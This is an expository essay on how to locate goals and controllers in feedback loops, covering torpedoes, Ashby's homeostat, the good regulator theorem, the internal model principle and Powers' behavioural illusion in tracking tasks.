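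Whether a person or a device is steering the car matters to anyone asking whose purpose it is, though the man on the road has to jump aside in both cases. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whose criticism Nahas discusses, considered a ship instead. While a human pilot is steering, even through instruments, we locate the purpose in him and not in a single whole made up of pilot and ship. Once an automatic device takes over, on the cybernetic account we have to locate the purpose in the sensor, the motor and the coupling between them. Jonas objected that this confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out. He may be right about the device, but his objection depends on facts about what is steering, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had excluded from their definition.

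In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some of the difficulties and that he should have offered his own definition. He now proposed that behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires some future thing, believes that behaving in a certain way will help bring it about, and behaves that way. The belief need not be conscious. If a chair collapses under a man, Taylor thought, we may say he believed it would hold him even if he had never considered the matter. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), the American philosopher Perry had started from a related idea, that an action has a purpose when it happens because it agrees with what the agent expects. Taylor also pointed out that Perry's article had reviewed a thesis almost identical to Rosenblueth and Wiener's, and that this earlier thesis had already used the thermostat as an example.

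On Taylor's definition, the torpedo has a purpose only if it has beliefs and desires. That takes us back to whether thermostats have beliefs, which behaviour alone did not settle.

### Searching for something that does not exist

According to Rosenblueth and colleagues, a system can reach a goal only if signals from the goal itself guide its behaviour at some point. But people often look for things that are not there. In a 1918 passage quoted by Nahas, Perry described a creature that hunts for a pin, though no particular one, and can keep hunting even if there is no pin nearby. A pin that is not there cannot reflect light into the creature's eyes, so it cannot send the signals that the account requires. Taylor raised the same difficulty in 1950.

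The hunter is responding to the empty drawers, but they would look the same to her if she were hunting for a button. Her search is a hunt for a pin because finding a pin would end it and finding a button would not. Perry's own solution was similar, in that he said a pin was related to the search as a key nobody has made is related to a lock it would fit. But this makes the goal something we infer about the hunter rather than observe in the room, which Rosenblueth and Wiener had wanted to avoid.

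Even a heating system can have this problem. Suppose a thermostat is set to 40 degrees, but the heater cannot get the room above 25. The room never reaches 40 degrees, so no signal can come from that state. The thermostat receives only the actual temperature, which it compares with its set-point. The 1943 paper therefore seems to be mistaken about where the signals have to come from. Feedback requires a signal about the present state and something to compare it with, but the desired state does not have to exist.

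This repair helps more with the thermostat than with the torpedo, which has no stored picture of a ship and only compares the noise on its left with the noise on its right. The two are equal in an empty, silent sea, just as they are when the torpedo is heading straight for a ship. Whether the torpedo is still seeking a ship in an empty sea depends on what it would do if one came by, and we can't tell that from its present course.

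### Choosing the goal after the event

An observer can wait for any process to end and then call the end its goal. Suppose that the torpedo misses, runs out of power and sinks. It has reached a final condition in which it has a definite spatial correlation with another object, the seabed, and a torpedo that misses is more certain to reach the seabed than it was to hit a ship. If "definite correlation" is the whole test, it is hard to see why the seabed was not its goal from the beginning.

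A hit doesn't show that the ship was the goal either, because the torpedo has also reached the source of the noise and destroyed itself. Taylor doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. We say that the torpedo was after the ship because we know that navies use torpedoes to sink ships.

Rosenblueth and colleagues had part of an answer, since the error that moves the rudder depends on the noise and not on the seabed. But to use this answer, an observer has to know what the torpedo would have done under different conditions, which the record of one voyage does not show.

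### Persistence

The biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosophers Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel included in their definitions of a goal-directed system the ability to reach its end from many starting points and despite many disturbances. Simon (1976), in *A Cybernetic Analysis of Goal-Directedness*, groups them with those who tried to replace talk of goals with terms that do not mention goals.

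Sommerhoff's version, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), depends on a match between a system's behavior and its circumstances. If the ship turns left, the torpedo's heading changes to match the ship's new position, so they still collide. The heading would also have matched if the ship had turned right. Braithwaite called this general feature *plasticity* and, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), measured it by the number of different circumstances in which a system would reach the same end by different causal routes.

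Nagel gave a more detailed analysis in *The Structure of Science* (1961). On his account, a system with features A and B is directed towards an end G if a change in A alone would take the system away from G, but any such change, within limits, causes a change in B that compensates for it. For the torpedo, A is the bearing of the ship and B is the angle of the rudder.

This rules out the seabed as the torpedo's goal. If someone ties a float to a sinking torpedo, nothing in the torpedo changes to compensate, but when the target ship moves, a homing torpedo's rudder moves too.

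A ball in a bowl is a harder case. It ends up at the bottom wherever on the side we release it, and it comes back if we flick it. It reaches the same end from many starts and after many disturbances, but few people would say it is trying to get there. The original 1943 classification excluded the ball because gravity supplies the energy, which makes its behaviour passive. Once Rosenblueth and Wiener had admitted the compass needle, though, they had little reason to exclude the ball.

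Nagel's solution was to require that A and B be independent, meaning that at the outset any value of one could occur with any value of the other. When a torpedo leaves its tube, its rudder can be at any angle, whatever the ship's bearing. But in a given bowl, the force that pushes the ball back depends entirely on how far up the side the ball is, so the ball fails the test.

This works only if we choose the right pair of features. The ball's speed *is* independent of its position at the outset, because we can release it anywhere at any speed, and afterwards its speed changes in a way that brings it back to the bottom. Nagel would need a further reason for choosing the force over the speed. That reason can't be that the force does the correcting, because "correcting" is one of the words the definition was supposed to explain.

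The test of persistence gives a sensible answer for a torpedo that misses because the ship is too fast, since it would have hit many slower ships. It gives a stranger answer for a torpedo that misses because it over-corrects, like the one that swung from 8 degrees to 12 and then to 18. Unless that torpedo starts exactly on course, it never steadies on a ship, so there is no range of disturbances it can correct for, and by this test it was never directed at the ship. The 1943 account has a similar problem. Rosenblueth and colleagues equated teleological behaviour with behaviour under negative feedback, but they also wrote that badly damped feedback turns positive at some frequencies. At those frequencies, the behaviour would not count as teleological. Perhaps we can accept this for a torpedo, but it is surely wrong about the patient with purpose tremor, who was trying to drink even as he spilled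 the water.

### Why the behaviour exists

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a different repair in *Teleological Explanations* (1976). He argued that a system does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs *because* it tends to bring about G. Under the second, more important condition, an explanation of why the behaviour occurs has to mention what behaviour of that kind leads to.

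Natural selection is the usual explanation for goal-directed behaviour in living things. Ayala's *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* (1970) described selection as a mechanistic process that accounts for the existence of end-directed structures. A torpedo homes in on its target because engineers tried various arrangements and kept one that steered into targets. In both cases, the results of earlier behaviour explain why the behaviour occurs now, without the future affecting the past.

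Wright's formula correctly implies that the ball has no goal. Rolling downhill tends to bring the ball to the bottom, but the ball rolls because of the slope directly under it. If we cut a deep groove halfway down the side, the ball will drop into it and stay there, since where rolling usually leads had no part in causing it to roll. If a potter shaped the bowl to collect balls, Wright could say that the bowl has its shape for the sake of collecting them, but the ball would still have no goal.

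The torpedo also keeps its goal when it misses. It turned towards the noise because such turns had led to hits in trials, and one miss does not change that history. The same holds for the torpedo that over-corrects, if it is a faulty copy of a design that works. If the design has never worked, it has no tendency to hit ships that could explain the steering. The only purpose left is that of the engineers, who hoped it would hit them.

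Explaining goals by history ignores what a thing can do now, which is a weakness. Like the accidental bicycle, a torpedo that came together by chance would have no goal on this account, however well it chased ships. A causal test for agents has the same weakness if it depends on how a system was made. Persistence is the more useful test for a ship's crew, who need to know whether the torpedo will keep chasing them.

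Neither repair covers every search. Looking through drawers tends to turn up pins, so Wright can explain a hunt for a pin in a room without one. But alchemists spent centuries looking for a stone that would turn lead into gold. Nothing they did would have produced it from any starting point, or had ever tended to produce it. Taylor's definition covers them, because they wanted the stone and believed that their methods would produce it. For people, at least, an account of goals seems to require some way of representing what does not exist, but it doesn't follow that a torpedo must have one.

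The two repairs can also assign different goals to the same working torpedo. In the Second World War, Allied ships towed noise-makers to divert torpedoes that homed on sound. By the test of persistence, a torpedo that hits the noise-maker has reached its goal, because it keeps steering toward the noise despite disturbances. On Wright's account, the torpedo has failed to reach its goal, because its makers kept that way of steering in order to hit ships.

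## Ashby's homeostat: must a regulator contain a model?

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, and finished it in 1948. The machine could change its own connections. A thermostat can't do this, so a heating thermostat that someone has wired to a cooler cannot correct the mistake. TIME's *The Thinking Machine* likened the homeostat to four storage batteries set in a square, and reported that Ashby thought it the closest thing yet to a synthetic human brain.

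Twenty-two years later, Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant claimed to have proved that anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. If they were right, we might be able to find the controller in a loop by looking for the part that models the rest.

### Four boxes that rewire themselves

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes the homeostat as four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the unit puts out a current roughly proportional to how far the magnet has turned from its central position. This current passes through coils in the other three units that push on their magnets. Two settings on each incoming current determine which way it pushes and how strongly.

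With some settings, the magnets return to the centre after somebody pushes one aside, but with others the push grows as it travels round the loop and the magnets swing away faster and faster. Each unit therefore has a stepping switch with 25 positions, whose values Ashby took from a table of random numbers. When the unit's magnet swings more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch steps through its positions until the magnet comes back. The four switches have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations, and no part of the machine picks out a promising one. The switching stops only at a combination that keeps all four magnets within the limit. Ashby called such a system *ultrastable*.

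Ashby tested the homeostat by disturbing it. With one unit connected to itself, he reversed a connection so that the magnet moved away from its central position instead of returning to it. The switch moved once, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings that failed before it reached one that worked. Later he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, because the new settings depended on the fibre, a feature of the magnets' surroundings that nobody had built into the machine.

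### Which units are the organism?

Ashby wanted to explain how animals learn, so some part of the homeostat had to stand for the animal. In a test with two units, he reversed Unit 1's effect on Unit 2 by hand. The magnets moved farther and farther from the center, and the switch in Unit 1 moved to a setting that reversed Unit 2's effect on Unit 1, compensating for his change. Ashby suggested that we could regard Unit 1 as the "organism" and his reversal as the work of an experimenter. He compared the reversal to taking a rat that has learned to turn right for food and putting it in a maze where the food is on the left.

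Ashby had built all the units alike, so nothing in Unit 1's construction made it the animal. He acknowledged that once we treat an organism and its environment as one system, the line between them becomes "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary".

In this test, though, there was a reason for the label, because Unit 1 could use its stepping switch to change how it responded and Unit 2 could not. With all four switches working, that difference disappears, and we can call any unit the organism and the other three its environment.

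The goals are easier to locate. If an engineer adjusted a unit's relay to close at 20 degrees, the unit would reject settings that it now keeps, so it stores a limit much as a thermostat stores a set-point. The homeostat has four such limits, one in each unit, and no further limit for the system as a whole.

A person's goal can also shape the machine without being stored in it. In a demonstration of training, Ashby moved Unit 1's magnet and watched Unit 2. If Unit 2 did not move the opposite way, he forced Unit 3's magnet to an extreme position. The relays respond only to how far a magnet has swung, so none of them could detect whether Unit 2 had moved the right way. To explain why the machine kept some responses and not others, we would have to count Ashby as part of the loop.

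### The theorem of Conant and Ashby

The homeostat found its settings by blind search. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) asked whether a successful regulator must be a model of what it regulates, however it came about. They hoped to reassure engineers who model a system, such as the traffic around an airport, before trying to control it, and to tell neurologists what to look for in the brain.

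Suppose that a regulator can do four things to a greenhouse in three kinds of weather:

| Weather | Heat gently | Leave alone | Open the vents | Heat fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | right | too cold | too cold | too hot |
| Mild | too hot | right | right | too hot |
| Hot | too hot | too hot | right | too hot |

The weather is the state of the system, and each cell gives the outcome. Conant and Ashby assume that each state has a fixed probability. They describe a regulator by the probability that it takes each action in each state, and score it by the *entropy* of the outcomes, which measures how varied they are:

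H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of outcome z, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same. The best regulators are those that make the entropy of the outcomes lowest.

Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. A regulator gets the cold and hot days right, but on mild days it chooses at random, with equal odds, between leaving the greenhouse alone and heating it gently. The greenhouse is at the right temperature with probability 5/6 and too hot with probability 1/6, so the entropy is about 0.65 bits. This regulator cannot be among the best, because heating less often on mild days would make the more common outcome even more common and so lower the entropy.

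The same argument works for any table. If a regulator's actions in the same state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another, we can always lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the more common outcome. So all the actions a best regulator takes in a given state lead to the same outcome. We can then pick one of those actions for each state and make the regulator take it every time, without changing the outcomes. The regulator's action is now a function of the system's state. Conant and Ashby called this the simplest kind of best regulator, and the function is what they meant by a model.

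### Why the theorem is weaker than its title

On mild days, leaving the greenhouse alone and opening the vents both work. A regulator that tosses a coin between the two on those days still keeps the greenhouse right every day, but its action is not a function of the weather, so it is a perfect regulator without being a model. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some of the best regulators are not models, but said that those are all unnecessarily complex. Their proof therefore applies to the simplest of the best regulators, while their title makes the claim for every good one. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism and credits earlier blog posts by the mathematician John Baez in 2016 and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth in 2021.

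The theorem is also weak because it requires so little of a model. A regulator that heats the greenhouse fully in all weathers produces the same outcome every day, so the outcome has zero entropy and the regulator counts among the best, even though it overheats the plants. Its action is a function of the weather, but a constant one, so it carries no information about the weather. Conant and Ashby began their paper with a set of "good" outcomes, but the measure they settled on does not use that set. As Ruffini (2025) remarks in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, minimizing entropy can favor outcomes that are trivial as long as they are predictable. If we knew only that a regulator was optimal in this sense, we could not tell what its goal was.

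Finally, the function relates the state of the system to the regulator's action, not to anything inside the regulator. A person, a spring or a lookup table could implement the function, with or without memory or prediction. Yet Conant and Ashby concluded that there could no longer be any question "whether the brain models its environment: it must". Their proof supports only the weaker claim, which few people had doubted, that the actions of an efficient and successful brain would depend on the state of its surroundings in a consistent way.

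### The internal model principle

In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published a stricter result in control engineering. According to their *internal model principle*, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain a working copy of the process that generates it.

The heated room gives the simplest example. An *integral* controller avoids the small error that proportional heating always left, by adding up past errors. Let R again be the set-point and D the temperature of the unheated room, and let H be the number of degrees that the heater adds, so that T = D + H. After each time step, the controller changes H by a fraction k of the error:

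next H = H + k(R − T)

Suppose k is a half, R is 20 and D is 10, and the heater is supplying 9 degrees, so the room is at 19. The error of one degree raises H to 9.5 and the room to 19.5. The next error is half a degree, which brings the room to 19.75, and so on towards 20. H stops changing only when T equals R, so if the room settles, it settles exactly at the set-point, whatever the value of D.

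When the error is zero, the controller's rule reduces to "next H = H". The disturbance is constant, so it follows the same rule, "next D = D". In that sense, the controller contains a copy of the process behind the disturbance. If the weather instead gets one degree colder at every step, the copy no longer matches that process. H then has to grow by one degree per step, which requires an error of two degrees, so the room stays two degrees too cold for as long as the outside temperature keeps falling. To match a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the controller would need to contain an oscillator.

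The principle depends on several assumptions, which Ruffini lists. The plant is linear, does not change over time and has a finite number of variables. A process of the same kind, which neither grows nor dies away, generates the disturbances and any changes in the set-point. It must be possible to stabilise the plant and to detect enough about its state to do so. One fixed controller must bring the error to zero in the long run, even if the plant differs slightly from what the designer expected.

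The last assumption matters because a controller could measure the weather directly and supply exactly R − D degrees of heat, with no store of past errors. But if the heater were 10 per cent weaker than expected, this controller would supply 9 degrees instead of 10 and leave the room at 19. The integral controller would make up the difference. The requirement of zero error also matters. An ordinary on/off thermostat lets the temperature swing around the setting, so the principle does not imply that the thermostat contains an internal model, and Ruffini points out that it has no integrator.

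Wonham and others later developed a more abstract version that does not require the plant to be linear. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) restate this version and find one of its assumptions hard to motivate. Its other assumptions include that nothing influences the environment, that the controller observes the whole state of the plant, and that the system eventually reaches its target states from any starting point and stays there.

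Baltieri and colleagues asked whether engineers and cognitive scientists mean the same thing by an internal model. Cognitive scientists often mean that the brain revises its beliefs in light of evidence, as Bayes' theorem prescribes. Baltieri and colleagues proved that whenever a controller has an internal model in the engineers' sense, an observer can also interpret it as holding and updating beliefs, though only about which states are possible, not how probable they are. These beliefs are odd because the controller's observations make no difference to them. For example, once the room has settled, the integral controller's reading always matches the set-point, so it gives no new information, and the controller carries on as if it knew that the weather would stay the same.

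An engineer who found an integrator in an unfamiliar device would therefore learn which disturbances it could cancel but not what its goal was, because the integrator is the same whether the dial is set to 15 degrees or 20.

### Regulators with no model in sight

James Watt's governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing further apart as the engine speeds up, and a linkage partly closes the throttle to let in less steam. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue against the idea that thinking must be computation. He imagined a computational governor that would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a correction and adjust the throttle. Watt's governor does not go through these steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine continually affect each other, and van Gelder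 denied that the angle represents the speed in any useful sense. He suggested that minds might be more like Watt's governor than like a computer.

The governor is consistent with what Conant and Ashby proved. When the engine is running steadily, each speed corresponds to one throttle opening, so the governor's action is a function of the engine's state. The governor is also consistent with the internal model principle. A heavier load needs more steam, and the weights let in more steam only if they drop, so the engine has to run a little slower. Since the governor never completely cancels the effect of a constant load, the principle doesn't require it to contain an integrator.

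The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on the opposite side, so a lamp on the left speeds up the right wheel and the vehicle turns towards the lamp. People who watch it easily come to think it is hunting the light. *Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) treats Braitenberg's vehicles as counterexamples to the good regulator theorem, because their apparent goals come from an observer's interpretation and not from any internal model.

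Braitenberg's light-seeking vehicles, which have just two wires connecting light sensors to motors, are counterexamples to the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." The theorem survives because it requires only that the regulator's action be a function of the system's state, and the speed of each motor is a function of the light. But if two wires are enough to make a model of a lamp, finding a model in one part of a loop is very weak evidence that that part is the agent.

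### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Virgo and colleagues kept the slogan that every good regulator has a model, but changed its meaning. In their set-up, an agent and an environment interact in deterministic steps. The agent, in state x, takes an action that depends only on x. The environment, in state y, changes in response and sends back a sensor reading. The agent then moves to a new state that depends on its old state and the reading. The pair (x, y) describes the whole system at any moment.

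The *good set* contains the pairs that an observer counts as acceptable. The observer's criterion can concern the environment, such as the temperature of a room, or the agent itself, such as an animal's body temperature. A *regulating set* is a non-empty subset of the good set that is closed, meaning that if the present pair belongs to it, so does the next. The agent is a *good regulator* if at least one regulating set exists.

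A simple thermostat has two states, heating and idle. The room warms by one degree a minute when the thermostat is heating and cools at the same rate when it is idle. The sensor reports "low" at 18 degrees or below, "middle" at 19 and "high" at 20 or above. "Low" starts the heating, "high" stops it and "middle" changes nothing. The observer counts temperatures from 18 to 20 as good. Once the system is running, it cycles through four pairs: heating at 18, heating at 19, idle at 20 and idle at 19. These four pairs form a regulating set. Heating at 20 is also good, but it cannot belong to a regulating set, because a minute later the room would be at 21.

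The observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. For each of its states, she collects the temperatures paired with that state in the regulating set. When it is heating, it "believes" that the room is at 18 or 19, and when it is idle, it "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20.

For this to count as a *belief interpretation*, the beliefs have to change as a careful reasoner's would. Such a reasoner starts with a set B of states the environment might be in, knows the action a and sees the reading s. She can then narrow the possibilities to

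update(B, a, s) = every state that action a can lead to from some state in B while producing reading s

Suppose a thermostat is heating, and its initial belief is that the room is at 18 or 19 degrees. After a minute, the room must be at 19 or 20, and a reading of "high" leaves only 20. The thermostat then goes idle, and its belief becomes "19 or 20", which is true but less exact than it could be. Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget in this way, but not to rule out a state that the evidence leaves open.

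For each state of the agent, the observer also takes the agent's goal to be the set of environment states paired with that state in the good set. In this example, the thermostat's goal is a temperature between 18 and 20, whatever state it is in.

The theorem links the two descriptions. An agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set, if and only if the beliefs defined in this way update consistently, at least one state of the agent has a belief that is not empty, and every belief lies within what the agent wants. The proof matches these conditions one by one with the definition of a regulating set. If we write V for the regulating set and G for the good set:

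- V is closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently.
- V is not empty exactly when some state has a belief that is not empty.
- V lies inside G exactly when every belief lies within what the agent wants.

This covers every good regulator, including the unnecessarily complex ones that Conant and Ashby had to leave out, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always "believes" the same thing about the door. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with nearly everything she finds out. They place many of the machines proposed as counterexamples between the two. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer must always begin by building a model, since nobody designs a doorstop that way.

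The theorem also doesn't determine what the beliefs are about. It applies to any environment that the agent could regulate, whether or not the agent is in it, so the two-state device has the same ambiguity that Dennett found in his thermostat.

### How free is the observer?

Virgo and colleagues call the agent the regulator, but they point out that their definitions treat agent and environment alike, except for a modelling choice about the order of events within a step. So we can make the room the agent in the thermostat example, keeping the same four pairs. A room at 18 degrees now "believes" that the thermostat is heating, a room at 20 "believes" that it is idle, and a room at 19 allows for either. With a small change in the order of events, the room is a good regulator too, just as swapping actions and observations earlier turned the environment into an agent.

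They accept this result. For them, an observer chooses the agent as part of taking a stance, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance. The good set is a claim about what *should* happen, so they do not expect to find it among the system's physical properties. A robot's designer can take the good set from the specification. A biologist might base it on a hypothesis about an organism's evolution. Another observer could attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system.

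This gives the observer a lot of freedom. If she counts every state as good, every system is a good regulator. She can also make the seabed the goal of a sunken torpedo. A pencil balanced exactly on its point in still air stays upright because nothing disturbs it. That single state is a regulating set, so the pencil is a good regulator of its own uprightness, even though a breath would knock it over. The version of the internal model principle that Baltieri and colleagues discuss would exclude the pencil, because it requires the system to reach its target from any starting point.

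The observer chooses the standard, but the system's behavior determines whether it meets that standard. She cannot call the thermostat a good regulator of *exactly* 19 degrees, because the room never stays at 19.

Horibe and Suzuki object that theories of this kind take a successful regulator as given and do not explain how it came to exist. This omission matters because a settled homeostat might behave just like a machine that somebody wired correctly by hand, and the same belief interpretation would fit both. But if somebody reversed a connection, only the homeostat would search for a new setting, because of its relays. The relays also give the observer a reason to prefer one good set, with all the magnets within about 45 degrees, to the many others she could choose. Horibe and Suzuki would probably want more than this, because they distinguish living things from artificial systems designed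 to meet objectives set from outside, and Ashby chose the angle at which the relays would close. But we can use that angle to predict when a switch will move without knowing who chose it.

### Regulation as compression

Ruffini tries to do without the observer's good set. He treats the world and the regulator as two computer programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a record, such as a list of temperatures. The *complexity* of a record is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A list that repeats one number a thousand times has low complexity, and a list of a thousand coin tosses almost always has high complexity. The regulator is good if the record is less complex with the regulator switched on than off. Δ is the difference between the two complexities.

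For Ruffini, the regulator contains a model of the world if the two programs share information, so that describing them together takes fewer bits than describing them separately. Call the number of bits saved M. His main theorem concerns somebody who sees the record and considers which pair of programs might have produced it, giving every extra bit of program length half the weight. The probability of any particular pair is then at most

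C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If Δ is 100 bits, the limit for a pair that shares only 90 bits is about a thousand times lower than for a pair that shares 100. The reasoning is that a world that produces a complicated record by itself must have a long program. If world and regulator together produce a simple record, a short joint description is the likelier explanation, and the joint description can be short only if the regulator's program has much in common with the world's. No program can compute these complexities exactly, so Ruffini suggests using ordinary compression software and comparing the sizes of the files.

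The theorem does not require the plant to be linear or the control to be perfect, so it covers the on/off thermostat. To apply it, someone also has to intervene by switching the regulator off, much as pushing off a riderless bicycle shows what it can do alone. The shared information is the same in both directions, so the intervention is needed to tell which part is the regulator.

Ruffini also says that the regulator behaves as if it were trying to make the record as simple as possible, though it need not calculate this. He concludes that when a regulator simplifies a record, we can reasonably infer that it probably uses a model and an objective. This is harder to accept, because his limit applies to each pair of programs separately. Many pairs that are each improbable can have a high combined probability, so the limit alone does not show that the regulator probably shares much with the world.

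The objective is also the same for every regulator, so it is a poor guide to any particular regulator's purpose. In the greenhouse, the regulator that keeps the plants at the right temperature and the one that overheats them both produce a record that repeats a single entry. The two records would compress almost equally well. So would records of their errors, because an error that is always 15 degrees is almost as easy to describe as one that is always zero.

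## A person tracking a cursor: what behaviour inside a loop reveals

Psychologists often study how a person works by changing something around her and recording what she does. If a louder noise makes her jump higher, they treat the relation between the noise and the jump as a fact about her. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that this method fails whenever the person is controlling something. In his view, now known as *perceptual control theory*, people vary what they do to keep what they perceive at a level they have set. Most of what an observer records is then the person's effort to cancel outside influences.

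### The tracking task

Powers tested this with a simple computer task. A practised volunteer held a stick that pivoted near her elbow and watched a short bar of light, the cursor, move up and down a screen. He asked her to keep the cursor level with the middle row of a grid of dots. The cursor's position was the sum of the position of the stick's handle and a slowly changing random number from the computer, called the disturbance. The volunteer could detect the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. Each run lasted about a minute and used a different disturbance.

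The cursor typically strayed from its target by about 2 per cent of the full scale, while the handle traced a mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between the disturbance and the handle was normally stronger than 0.99, where 1 would be a perfect relation, and Powers himself often reached 0.998. The correlation between the cursor and the handle was normally below 0.1. The volunteer's hand movements therefore matched a disturbance she could not see almost exactly in mirror image, and seemed unrelated to the cursor she was watching. A psychologist who knew only these correlations would probably dismiss the cursor as irrelevant, although the disturbance could affect her only through the cursor.

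### The behavioural illusion

Let c be the position of the cursor, r the position where the person wants it, o the position of the handle and d the disturbance. G is the person's gain, and F is how far the cursor moves for each unit of handle movement. Then

o = G(r − c)

c = F o + d

Putting the second equation into the first gives

o = G(r − d) / (1 + F G)

The person here plays the same role as the thermostat in the heated room. If she wants the cursor at zero, we can work out how far she moves the handle for each unit of disturbance, and how much of that unit still remains in the cursor's position.

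| Person's gain G | Effect of the handle F | Handle movement per unit of disturbance | Cursor movement per unit of disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | −0.980 | 0.0196 |
| 100 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.0099 |
| 50 | 2 | −0.495 | 0.0099 |

Doubling the person's gain changes the handle's movement by about 1 per cent, but making the handle twice as effective nearly halves that movement. When FG is large, the handle moves by about −1/F for each unit of disturbance, whatever the value of G. What looks like the person's response therefore depends almost entirely on the equipment. Powers called this the *behavioural illusion*.

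He demonstrated it by changing the equipment. In one version, the handle had three times as much effect near the edges of the screen as in the middle. The graph of handle position against disturbance curved to match, as the equations predicted, but most volunteers noticed no difference. Someone who had only the graph might have attributed the curve to the volunteers rather than to the equipment.

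Powers thought the illusion was common outside tracking tasks. Suppose a rat gets one food pellet for every 10 presses of a lever and keeps its supply at two pellets a minute, which takes 20 presses a minute. If the experimenter raises the requirement to 20 presses per pellet, the rat has to press 40 times a minute to get the same amount of food. If she instead keeps the requirement at 10 presses but adds one free pellet a minute, the rat needs only 10 presses a minute. The rate of pressing doubles in the first case and halves in the second, although nothing about the rat has changed. Powers noted that the rule fails on extreme schedules, where the effort becomes excessive.

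Following events round the loop one at a time, from stimulus to response to the next stimulus, instead of using the algebra quickly gives wrong results. If G is 50 and the disturbance pushes the cursor up by 1, the person moves the handle to −50, which sends the cursor to −49, so she moves the handle to 2,450. Real people do not do this because a hand takes time to move, and the cursor changes as the hand moves. Powers therefore let the handle move only a fraction of the way to its calculated position at each step. With a fraction of 1/51, the handle goes straight to −0.98 and stays there. With any fraction over 2/51, the swings grow, like those of the over-correcting torpedo.

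The near-zero correlation between cursor and handle needs a further explanation, because with r at zero the first equation makes the handle exactly −G times the cursor, which would give a correlation of −1. Powers found that his results fitted a person whose handle position depends on the error accumulated over time, as in an integral controller. The cursor's error then determines the handle's *speed*. A handle that wanders up and down for a long time has almost no correlation with its own speed, because it passes through each position about as often on the way up as on the way down. The person's own small errors weaken the correlation further. Powers concluded that "the very basis of experimental psychology breaks down". That seems too strong, because a psychologist who compared the cursor with the handle's speed would have had a much better chance of finding the connection.

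### The same problem in engineering

Engineers usually know the controller and want to learn about the plant. They often have to do this while the controller is running, because the plant is unstable without it or switching it off would be dangerous or expensive. They call this *closed-loop identification*, and Abdalmoaty and Smith (2024) survey the methods for it in *Small Noise Analysis of Non-Parametric Closed-Loop Identification*.

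Suppose an engineer doesn't know F and makes a *direct* estimate of it by dividing the recorded movements of the cursor by those of the handle. If r is zero and the person is perfectly regular, the handle is always −G times the cursor, so the engineer gets −1/G. With a gain of 50, that is −0.02, when the right answer is 1. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) derives the general result that the estimated plant approaches minus the inverse of the controller as noise grows relative to any outside test signal.

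This is the behavioural illusion in reverse. In the illusion, a psychologist plots the handle against the disturbance to learn about the person, but the plot describes the equipment. Here, an engineer plots the cursor against the handle to learn about the equipment and gets a description of the person instead. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) attributes the engineer's problem to noise that reaches both the recorded input and the recorded output through the loop.

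The usual remedy is to add a known test signal, w, to the plant's input. With r still at zero, the recorded output divided by the recorded input is

(F w + d) / (w − G d)

This is −1/G with no test signal and F with no disturbance, so the result depends on the relative sizes of the test signal and the disturbance. Because G multiplies the disturbance, a strong controller requires a very large test signal. If F is 1 and G is 50, even a test signal a hundred times the size of the disturbance can give an answer anywhere from about 0.66 to 2.02.

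Engineers can do better by using their record of w. In the *joint input-output* method, they measure how much of the test signal appears in the plant's output and how much in its input, and divide the first by the second. If the disturbance is unrelated to w, its effects average out in a long enough record. The *indirect* method needs only the response of the output to w, which we can call T, but the engineer must also know the controller. Since T = F/(1 + FG), she can solve for the plant:

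F = T / (1 − T G)

In the example, T is about 0.0196. If she measures 0.0194 instead, an error of about 1 per cent, her estimate of F falls from 1 to about 0.65. Abdalmoaty and Smith show that this difficulty is general, since all the estimates they study are poor at frequencies where the control is good. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) adds that the indirect method can converge on the truth for linear systems whatever the noise spectrum, but for nonlinear systems it only reduces the bias. Direct methods can also work, though they may need a correct model of the noise.

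The remedy works for people too. In the tracking task, the experimenter generated and recorded the disturbance, so she can use it as the known outside signal. Dividing the handle's response to it by the cursor's response gives the person's gain. In the first row of the table above, −0.980 divided by 0.0196 gives −50, and in the second row, −0.990 divided by 0.0099 gives −100. The evidence of the gain is in the small errors the person failed to correct, which are easy to mistake for noise.

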